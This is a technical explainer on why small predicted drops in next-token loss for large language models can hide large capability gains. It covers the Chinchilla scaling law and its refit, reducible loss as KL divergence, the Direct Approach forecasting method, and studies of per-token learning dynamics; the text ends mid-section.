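# Why small drops in next-token loss can come with large gains in what language models can do

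## What next-token loss measures and how little it is predicted to fall

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are short chunks of text; a common English word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers run it over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and keep adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that it assigns more probability to the token that actually came next. Post-training, chiefly fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, then turns this general predictor into a model that answers questions and carries out tasks.

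Next-token loss, or simply loss, is the score that pretraining pushes down. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, and change the sign. The loss is the average of these numbers over all the tokens of a text. Here is the sentence "The kettle boiled and she made tea", scored from its second word on, with invented but plausible probabilities:

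| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
| boiled | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| and | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| she | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| made | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| tea | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| full stop | 0.35 | 1.05 |

The average is 2.67 nats. A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and a loss one nat lower on a token means the model gave that token 2.72 times the probability. Some authors prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is about 14, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 14 equally likely tokens.

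Nearly half the total comes from "kettle", and no model could reduce that part much, because many nouns can follow "The" at the start of a story. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some loss, called the irreducible loss. Any additional loss a real model has is reducible loss.

People measure a model's usefulness with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Next-token loss doesn't measure usefulness, but researchers can forecast it from small experiments with a short formula, which they can't do for most benchmark scores.

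### The scaling law

Forecasting of loss began with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found that loss falls as a power law in model size, the amount of data and training compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. The exponents are tiny, and on the 2020 compute curve, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that halving the loss on this curve from 6 to 3 took about a million times more compute.

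A pure power law predicts that loss will approach zero as compute grows, even though some words can't be predicted with certainty from the preceding text. As a result, it can underestimate the loss of larger models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted such a law to the five smallest models of Pythia, a public family of language models, and extended it to the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. The paper reports that the predicted loss was 0.50 nats too low.

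The formula now in general use has a floor built in. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the entropy of the text. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters predicts less well than the ideal predictor. The last term is the loss added because the model is trained for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The formula is named after Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test their conclusions.

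A developer with a fixed compute budget C has to split it between the two penalties. Training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and doubling the model means halving the data. The best split is the one where a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as the lost data would cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

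Combine this with C = 6ND and the best N grows as C to the power β/(α+β), while the best D grows as C to the power α/(α+β). Now put those back into the formula. The model term shrinks as C to the power −αβ/(α+β), and so does the data term, because the two exponents have swapped places. Their sum therefore follows a single power law:

$$L_{\text{opt}}(C) - E = K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

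where K is a constant. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, state the same result. It is the reducible loss that follows the power law. The total loss does not, and most of the apparent paradox in this subject starts from that difference.

Two sets of constants are in circulation. The 2022 paper printed E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the paper's figures, and found that the printed formula did not fit them. Rounding caused part of the mismatch, because cutting β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at a typical dataset size. The rest came from an optimiser that had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The printed constants also implied about 70 training tokens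 per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The 2024 refit removes that contradiction, with E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

With these exponents, γ is 0.178, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.178, or about 0.66, removing about a third of it.

### The reference step

Epoch AI, the research institute behind the refit, lists Grok 4 as the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Take a compute-optimal run of that size and make it ten times larger. Under the refitted law the best model grows from about 2.3 to 7.5 trillion parameters and its training text from 36 to 110 trillion tokens. The loss does this:

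| | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for finite model size | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| Penalty for finite training | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Total loss, in nats | 1.864 | 1.848 |
| Perplexity | 6.45 | 6.35 |

The drop is 0.016 nats, or 0.85 per cent. If it were spread evenly over the text, the probability of each correct token would rise by a relative 1.6 per cent, for example from 50 per cent to 50.8 per cent. The constants printed in 2022 give a slightly larger drop of about 0.025 nats, or 1.4 per cent.

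At the start of the step, only 0.047 nats of reducible loss remain, so even a run of infinite size could lower the total loss by at most 2.5 per cent. The tenfold run achieves a third of that possible reduction.

A gigawatt of power is roughly enough for a tenfold step of this kind. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and the computing power of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overheads. At that rate, one gigawatt can run about 640,000 chips. Vigl (2026), in *Machine-Learning Scaling Laws for LHC Physics*, gives about 10²⁰ FLOP a day for an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory. If the chips do useful work at 40 per cent of that peak for 100 days, the run comes to 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic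 roughly doubles the speed and raises the total to about 5 × 10²⁷. A six-month run would approach 10²⁸, while a run using only half the site would fall back towards 10²⁷. As a check, Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in 90 to 100 days. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, that is 1.4 × 10²⁷.

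Real runs will not follow the reference step exactly. It assumes that all the compute goes into pretraining, but developers have been moving some of it to post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got a better model with less training compute by scaling up post-training. The reference step also assumes the split between model size and text that minimises loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately train a smaller model on far more text because a small model is cheaper to run. Finally, the formula assumes that no text is repeated. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that never used up their corpus, but 110 trillion tokens of fresh text may be hard to find.

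### How far the formula can be trusted

Both sets of constants were fitted to small, old models. The largest fixed compute budget in the 2022 experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the reference step begins at about 170,000 times that. This is too far to extrapolate with confidence. Several groups have tested extrapolations, but over much shorter ranges.

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that the formula describes the original Chinchilla data well when fitted to all of it. When they fitted it only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for runs up to 50 times larger were visibly worse. *Meta Models* (2026) reports the size of such errors for Delphi, a newer set of runs. A Chinchilla law fitted to Delphi's 81 smaller runs missed the losses of the larger ones, which used up to 333 times as much compute, by 0.149 nats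 on average, or nine times the reference drop. The Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats, which is still slightly more than the reference drop.

Part of the problem is that more than one curve fits the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for all the versions of the formula that fit a set of runs at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. They did this for four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and extrapolated each version to 300 times the largest run. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset, which is more than a tenfold step in compute.

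The advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training data has held up better than the forecasts of loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and still reached the same advice. But the advice becomes less certain as scale grows. For runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

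So the third decimal of 1.848 is not meaningful, and the second is doubtful. E also depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, so a laboratory with different data would see different totals. The rough size of the drop, a few hundredths of a nat at most, is probably right. Even if the refit understated it by a factor of three, the loss would fall by less than 3 per cent.

Earlier predicted drops in loss were small too. *The Scaling Paradox* puts the training compute of GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, about 70 times more. Under the refitted law, two compute-optimal runs of those sizes would differ by 0.09 nats, which is under 5 per cent of the loss. (GPT-3 was not compute-optimal, because it was trained on too little text for its size, so the true gap was probably wider.) Forethought nevertheless describes the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a very perceptible leap,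 and few people who used both models would disagree. The next tenfold increase in compute is predicted to lower the loss by about a sixth as much, which is a change of under 1 per cent.

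## What an average over all tokens leaves out

The predicted drop in loss for the reference step is 0.85 per cent, and it would be small however much the larger model had gained. It is a percentage of the total loss, and no model can remove more than a small part of that loss. It also measures the improvement on a single token, while people use models to write pages of text and whole programs.

### The floor inside the percentage

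Only about 2.5 per cent of the total loss is still reducible at the start of the step, so a 0.85 per cent drop in the total loss is a 34 per cent drop in the reducible loss.

The size of the floor doesn't depend on how good a model is. Suppose a random digit were inserted after every token of the test text. The best any model can do is give each of the ten digits an equal chance, which results in a loss of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, per digit. With half the tokens now random digits, the average loss rises to 2.08 nats and the drop between the two models shrinks from 0.85 to 0.38 per cent, even though both predict the real words exactly as well as before. Ordinary text is full of things that are unpredictable in much the same way, such as surnames, prices, dates and free choices between synonyms.

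If abilities depend on the reducible part of the loss, some should keep improving after the total loss has almost stopped falling. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found an example with images in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict pictures one colour value at a time. At a resolution of 8 by 8 pixels, an image is 192 tokens with a loss floor of about 600 nats, and models with a billion parameters came within a few nats of it. The team also fine-tuned models trained on 32-by-32 images to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. Classification error kept falling as a power law in model size, even among models so large that their image-prediction loss had flattened out. Henighan and colleagues suggested that much of the meaning of an image may lie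 in the "last few bits". The result shows that larger models can keep getting better at a task after the loss curve flattens, but it is only suggestive for text, because the pictures were tiny and the classifiers had extra training on labels.

### From one token to a thousand

Over a text of 1,000 tokens, about 750 English words, a drop of 0.016 nats per token adds up to 16 nats. Adding logarithms means multiplying probabilities, so the larger model gives the whole text a probability e¹⁶, or nearly 9 million, times higher (7.6 million using the unrounded drop). Statisticians call this factor a likelihood ratio. This is its value for a typical text. It would be much larger for some texts and below 1 for any text to which the smaller model gives a higher probability.

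The ratio doesn't measure ability either, because it grows with the length of the text. Over 10,000 tokens, the same drop gives a factor of about 10⁶⁹, which vastly overstates how much better the larger model is, while the average per token makes the gain look negligible.

### What the reducible loss measures

The reducible loss has an exact meaning, provided that the fitted constant E equals the true entropy of text. Write p(x) for the true probability that token x comes next after some stretch of text, and q(x) for the probability the model gives it. The expected loss then splits in two:

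$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy is the irreducible loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from using q when the true distribution is p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that the loss is exactly the sum of these two terms and that the entropy depends only on the task, so more parameters and more data can reduce only the KL divergence.

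Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true probabilities after "she made" are 0.5 for "tea", 0.3 for "coffee" and 0.2 for a third word, and the model gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The entropy is 1.030 nats and the model's expected loss is 1.060, so the KL divergence is 0.030, close to the average reducible loss after the reference step. The average before the step is 0.047 nats, which is what the model would have if it gave "tea" 0.375. So if the errors were the same on every token, the step would be like raising the model's probability for "tea" from 0.375 to 0.40 when the true probability is 0.5.

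Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, also interpret the KL divergence of a calibrated model as the information about the next token that the model failed to use from the preceding text. A model is calibrated if tokens appear as often as it predicts, so that those it gives a 70 per cent probability appear 70 per cent of the time. A calibrated model can still predict poorly. One that ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency in the language would be perfectly calibrated. In the paper, adjusting the probabilities of 45 public models after training reduced their loss by less than 0.34 per cent, so most of their remaining avoidable loss probably came from unused information rather than poor calibration.

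### How long an ideal judge would need

KL divergence also measures how hard it is to tell two sources of text apart. Imagine a judge who knows both p and q, and who reads a passage to decide whether it is real text or the model's. Each token multiplies the judge's odds by p/q, which is the same as adding ln(p/q) to the logarithm of the odds. If the passage is real, the average addition is the KL divergence, in other words the reducible loss. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to reach 100 to 1 has to collect ln 100, or 4.61 nats, so the number of tokens needed is about

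$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{L - E}$$

This is 4.61/0.047, or 98 tokens, before the reference step and 148 tokens after it. The table shows the same calculation for compute-optimal runs with the training compute of GPT-3 and GPT-4, using the 2024 refit throughout.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats) | Share of total loss | Tokens the ideal judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 0.177 | 8.9% | 26 |
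| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 0.084 | 4.4% | 55 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.047 | 2.5% | 98 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 0.031 | 1.7% | 148 |

Every tenfold increase in compute makes the passage about 1.5 times longer, whatever odds the judge requires. The reference step is moderate on this scale. The ideal judge would still detect the larger model within a long paragraph.

The formula applies only to real text. If the model wrote the passage, the average evidence per token is the divergence with p and q swapped, which the loss doesn't measure. The two divergences are close when the distributions are close (0.030 and 0.032 nats in the tea example). But a model writing a long passage builds on its own earlier tokens and can drift into contexts that real text never contains.

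### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used this quantity as the basis for a method of forecasting advanced AI, which became known as the Direct Approach. Its central assumption is that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, even over a long stretch, then the model must be at least about as good at that work. The outside *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives an example from software. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI produced a code repository, that is sufficient but not necessary evidence that the AI can program.

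The method uses a measure called k-performance, the number of tokens of a model's output that a judge needs, on average, to recognise it reliably. In a chess example where each move counts as one sample, a program with a k-performance of 250 would usually finish a game before a grandmaster could be sure it wasn't human. To make a forecast, one chooses the k that a task requires, works out the reducible loss at which a judge would need that many tokens, and uses the scaling law to find the training compute needed to reach that loss.

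Humans are slower than the ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence from each token by a "slowdown" factor. A slowdown of 50 means a human needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge. They note that the arithmetic is the same if humans notice only a fiftieth of the evidence.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* used the method to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It used a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the required k, based on the length of a scientific paper, and a median of 53 for the slowdown. It then combined the resulting compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware and better algorithms. The model gave a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029, though Epoch AI warned readers not to take the output as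 its authors' overall view.

With a slowdown of 53, a human judge would need about 5,200 tokens before the reference step and 7,800 after it. The middle of the k range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 21,000 tokens. Under the refitted law, reaching 21,000 tokens at odds of 100 to 1 would take roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,600 times the compute at the start of the step. The forecast assumed better algorithms, which would reduce the compute needed.

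These results depend heavily on E. The reducible loss is the total loss minus E, a small difference between two much larger numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats for E, while the whole reducible loss at the start of the step is 0.047. If the total loss stays at 1.864, the ideal judge needs 60 tokens instead of 98 when E is one standard error lower, and 270 when it is one standard error higher. Barnett and Besiroglu based their forecast on the 2022 scaling law, which they later corrected with two coauthors. The 2022 law's unrounded constants, which the refit team found in the source file of the Chinchilla paper, put E at 1.693 and give 58 tokens before the step and 83 after.

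Newer work has not settled the value of the floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues place it between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte for recent web text, and call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results. At about 4.7 bytes per token, the range spans 0.35 nats per token, seven times the reducible loss at the start of the reference step.

E may not be the entropy of text. Henighan and colleagues state that equating the two assumes a transformer would match the true distribution exactly, given unlimited data and then unlimited size. If it wouldn't, part of E comes from the transformer's design, and a different kind of model could remove that part. E also depends on how much context a model can read. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses the fact that extra context never raises the entropy of the next token, so a model that reads 100,000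 tokens of context may have a lower E than one that reads 2,000.

The slowdown factor has even less evidence behind it. Epoch AI took its median and spread, from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th, from an internal poll, and conceded that it had no reliable data on how quickly trained people can spot model-written text. Across that range, the human judge's 5,200 tokens could be anything from under 1,000 to about 28,000. A constant factor may also be the wrong model, because people notice some errors much more easily than others. No human reader would notice a slight excess of commas that an ideal judge could use, but a human can immediately spot a contradiction between two paragraphs. As models improve, the remaining errors might become easier or harder for people to see, and the average loss can't be used to tell which is happening.

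Even a perfect measurement of distinguishability would not show how useful a model is. Barnett and Besiroglu point out that a program can play excellent Go without playing like a human. For this reason, the companion post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* presents the method as an upper bound on how hard it is to train a model that can think reliably over long sequences. Epoch AI lowered its compute estimates to allow for this, but had to guess by how much. The method could also underestimate the difficulty, because the scaling law describes loss on general internet text, and a model could imitate the average web page perfectly without having learned to write a good scientific paper. The Direct Approach gives the reducible loss a clear meaning, but its dates depend on an irreducible loss that no one has measured precisely and a slowdown factor taken from an office poll.

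### Which part of the loss shrinks

The split into entropy and divergence depends on an E that nobody can observe. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, divide the loss using only quantities that they can compute from a model's output. They start from the rank of the correct token, which is the number of tokens that the model rated higher. They sort all the tokens of a test text by this rank e, and for each rank they record the share of tokens that fall there, pₑ, and the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token, Qₑ. In a toy case with three ranks, this might give:

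| Tokens rated above the correct one (e) | Share of cases (pₑ) | Typical probability of the correct token (Qₑ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The loss is minus the sum of pₑ ln Qₑ, or 0.906 nats here. Let C be the sum of the Qₑ, here 1.05, and let qₑ = Qₑ/C, so that the qₑ add up to one. The loss then separates exactly:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_e p_e\ln p_e}_{\text{error-entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_e p_e\ln\frac{p_e}{q_e}}_{\text{self-alignment}} - \underbrace{\ln C}_{\text{confidence}}$$

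Error-entropy is the entropy of the correct token's rank. It is low when the correct token nearly always has the same rank, which in a trained model is at or near the top. Self-alignment is the KL divergence between how often the correct token lands at each rank and the share of probability that the model gives it there. Confidence lowers the loss, and it is larger when the model gives little probability to the tokens it ranks below the correct one. In the toy case, error-entropy is 0.938, self-alignment is 0.017 and confidence is 0.049, so the loss is 0.938 + 0.017 − 0.049 = 0.906.

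The distinction matters because some changes in loss don't affect which token a model prefers. Making all its probabilities sharper or flatter changes the loss but not the ranking of tokens, so error-entropy stays the same.

Yan and colleagues computed the three terms for 32 public models, from 14 million to 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text, web pages from the C4 collection and GitHub code. They fitted a power law in model size to each term. The table gives R², the share of the variation across all 32 models that the fit accounts for.

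| | Wikipedia | C4 | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Error-entropy | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Self-alignment | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Confidence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Of the three terms in the loss, only error-entropy follows model size about as closely as the loss itself does. Self-alignment tends to get slightly worse in larger models, and confidence has no consistent trend. Error-entropy accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of the loss in small models and less in large ones. According to the paper, loss falls more slowly than a pure power law at large scale because the two terms that don't scale make up a growing share of it.

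The evidence doesn't fully support that explanation. Error-entropy fits only slightly better than the plain loss, and within two of the model families the plain loss fits better on C4. More seriously, the team fitted power laws without an irreducible constant, or floor. Such a constant would produce the same slowdown, and they did not test their account against it. Error-entropy must also have a floor, because even a perfect predictor can't always rank the right noun first after "The".

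The narrower result, that scale mainly improves how well a model ranks the correct token, looks sound for these models. But it doesn't reveal a large gain behind the small drop in loss, because error-entropy falls with model size at nearly the same rate as the loss. Error-entropy is also an average over every token in the text, including commas.

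## Which tokens account for the improvement

An average drop of 0.016 nats per token could come from very different changes in a model. If the reference step lowered the loss equally on every token, each correct token would become 1.6 per cent more probable, which is too small a change for a reader to notice. If it helped only one token in a hundred, the loss on each of those would fall by 1.6 nats, which would raise the correct token's probability about fivefold, for example from 10 to 50 per cent.

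| Share of tokens that improve | Gain on each (nats) | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.016 | 1.016 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.17 |
| 1% | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 9 million |

The last row is unrealistic, because a token can become nine million times more probable only if the smaller model assigned it a probability below one in nine million. The 1 per cent row is possible, and would mean six or seven greatly improved tokens on a page of 500 words. How useful the improvement is depends on which tokens they are. A model that becomes five times more likely to write the right number at the hard steps of a calculation is much more useful, while the same gain in guessing the names of villages adds little.

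### Skills learned one at a time

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a theory in which all gains are concentrated. The theory has three hypotheses. The first is that predicting text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. The second is that some quanta are useful more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The third is that how often each quantum is needed follows a power law.

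Number the quanta from the most used to the least used. Quantum k then helps on a share of tokens

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where the zeta function in the denominator is just the constant that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that each token depends on a single quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of a on the tokens they cover and b on all the others. The others are the tail of the power law, and the tail shrinks as n to the power −α. The average loss is therefore

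$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

A model learns each quantum in a single jump, but there are so many quanta that the average loss falls smoothly. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta learned, n, is proportional to model size, so the loss follows a power law in model size with the same exponent α.

Under these assumptions, a model can learn much more while its loss falls only slightly. In the reference step, the best model grows from 2.3 to 7.5 trillion parameters, so it would learn 3.3 times as many quanta. But the penalty for finite model size falls by only 0.008 nats, because each new quantum is rarely needed to predict text.

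Calculating from the training data gives a lower figure. If a model must see a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, the number of quanta it can learn from D tokens grows as D to the power 1/(α+1), and the loss falls with an exponent of α/(α+1). The refitted data exponent of 0.366 then implies that three times as much text is enough for about twice as many quanta. The theory also doesn't match the refitted scaling law in detail, since a size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.258, not 0.366. "Two or three times as many skills" is therefore an illustration of how the theory works, not an estimate.

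Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each input was a string of zeros and ones. The first part identified the subtask, and the answer depended on whether the number of ones at three particular positions in the second part was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. Small neural networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law. Abrupt gains on individual subtasks can therefore produce a smooth fall in average loss, at least on data designed to suit the theory.

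Real text was messier. The team measured the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers). Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models brought more tokens close to zero. These tokens contribute little to the average loss, most of which comes from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, or about 3.5 to 7 nats. The losses didn't cluster around two values, as they should if each token depended on one quantum that a model had either learned or not.

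The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly between one model size and the next, but more often it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues use terms from genetics for the two cases. They call the abrupt ones monogenic, because they would depend on one quantum, and the gradual ones polygenic, because several quanta would each help a little. Allowing for polygenic tokens keeps the theory consistent with gradual improvement, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. The researchers concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also trained only one model of each size, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise.

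They then looked for the quanta. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, they computed the gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to lower the loss on that token. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, since these probably depend on similar mechanisms in the network. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numbered sequence, although the number to predict was different each time. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24 on logarithmic axes, while the theory predicted −1.08. They estimated the uncertainty of this slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with many others.

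### Following single tokens through training

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of concentrated learning directly by recording the loss on individual tokens throughout training. The loss on a typical token stayed high, fell over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. Across three independent runs, the loss on the same token fell at much the same point, which makes random noise an unlikely explanation.

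They fitted a sigmoid to the history of each token:

$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))\bigr]$$

The variable a is the position along some axis, such as the training step. The loss drops by Δᵢ to a lower plateau, ℓᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ, and λᵢ sets how sharp the drop is. The midpoint of the drop, τᵢ, is the token's learning time. Each token's rate of improvement is a single pulse centred on its learning time, and is close to zero before and after.

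The slope of the average loss at any moment is the average of all these pulses. The pulses looked nearly the same for tokens learned early and late, so Wang and colleagues replaced them all with one average pulse g. If p(τ) is the distribution of learning times, then

$$-\frac{dL}{da} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(a-\tau)\,d\tau$$

The measured distribution has a long tail close to a power law, with models learning many tokens early and fewer and fewer later. Combined with the average pulse, this distribution closely reproduced the actual slope of the loss curve in three sets of experiments.

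| What varied | Size of model | Training text | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 1, plus 2 repeats |
| Amount of text | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion tokens | 50 |
| Model size | about 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion tokens each | 60 |

The paper's summary mentions models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens, but no single run used both maximums.

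Late drops in a token's loss are about as large as early ones, so a loss curve flattens mainly because fewer tokens are going through their drop at any one time. The median drop was about 0.8 nats, which makes a token 2.3 times more probable. If frontier models learn in the same way, an average improvement of 0.016 nats would correspond to about one token in fifty going through its drop during the reference step. The 0.047 nats of reducible loss at the start would correspond to about 6 per cent of tokens that had yet to go through theirs. This calculation is rough because it uses the median drop instead of the mean and applies it to models more than a thousand times larger.

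The sigmoid fits don't prove that learning happens in discrete steps. A sigmoid with a low λ slopes gently, so the method can also fit tokens whose loss falls gradually, and if a token's loss drops several times, the fit mostly captures the largest drop. Wang and colleagues say they chose the sigmoid as a simple way to locate the main drop and don't claim that losses follow it exactly. Their results are compatible with the gradual, many-stage improvement that Michaud and colleagues saw on most tokens.

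An experiment on artificial data gave better evidence that the mix of difficulty in the training text shapes the loss curve. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic problems of ten lengths, with longer problems taking more operations to solve. The network learned the short problems first and the long ones last. When all ten lengths were equally common, the average loss fell in nearly a straight line over most of training instead of following the power law seen with real text.

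### What models learn late

The same study sorted tokens by type and compared their average learning times. Models learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first. Mathematics and factual material came next, followed by question answering and explicit reasoning, and code came last. Models also learned rare tokens later than common ones.

The model also took longer to learn tokens that depend on distant context. Wang and colleagues measured this dependence as the shortest stretch of preceding text that gave the model 90 per cent of the predictive performance it had with the full context. Average learning time rose steadily with this length, up to tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context. A model can complete "of the" from the previous word or two, but it may need a definition from two pages earlier to predict which variable a program will use next.

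If this order holds at larger scales, the gains from a bigger run should come disproportionately from code, reasoning, rare words and long-range dependencies. People pay for models mostly for what they can do with such material. But the order is based on averages over groups that overlap heavily, and every type of text contains easy tokens. The order also depends partly on the training data, because a model that saw more code would presumably learn it sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that the balance of their corpus may be one reason the models learned Chinese tokens slightly later than English ones.

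Learning times also help in choosing training data, which is some evidence that they measure something real. The team trained a model with 290 million parameters, estimated the learning times of a billion candidate tokens, and selected texts in which many tokens had learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more of those texts and fewer of the least suitable ones. The loss on ordinary held-out text fell 11 per cent faster than with the original data. In another run, they kept adjusting the mix according to predictions of what the model was about to learn, and the loss fell about 12 per cent faster.

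On the arithmetic problems, the same approach reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, and the speed-up was larger later in training. Loss on the problems dropped earlier, but the drops were no stronger. The gain was much smaller on real text, possibly because the tokens a model is ready to learn are mixed in with many that it isn't ready for or has already learned, and the developer has to train on the whole passage.

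### Tokens that get worse and tokens that are noise

The average loss also hides the fact that many tokens get worse. An early demonstration came from Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, who continued training TinyLlama, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of web pages about mathematics. They followed the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens and sorted them into four classes:

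| Loss during the extra training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| Fell from high to low | 26% |
| Rose from low to high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

About a quarter of the tokens accounted for the marked improvement, while about an eighth got worse. A quarter is far more than one in a hundred, but this model was small and new to the subject, so it had a lot left to learn.

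Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how far such gains and losses cancel out in models with 14 to 472 million parameters. Their measure compares the net change in loss with the total of all the changes, ignoring their signs:

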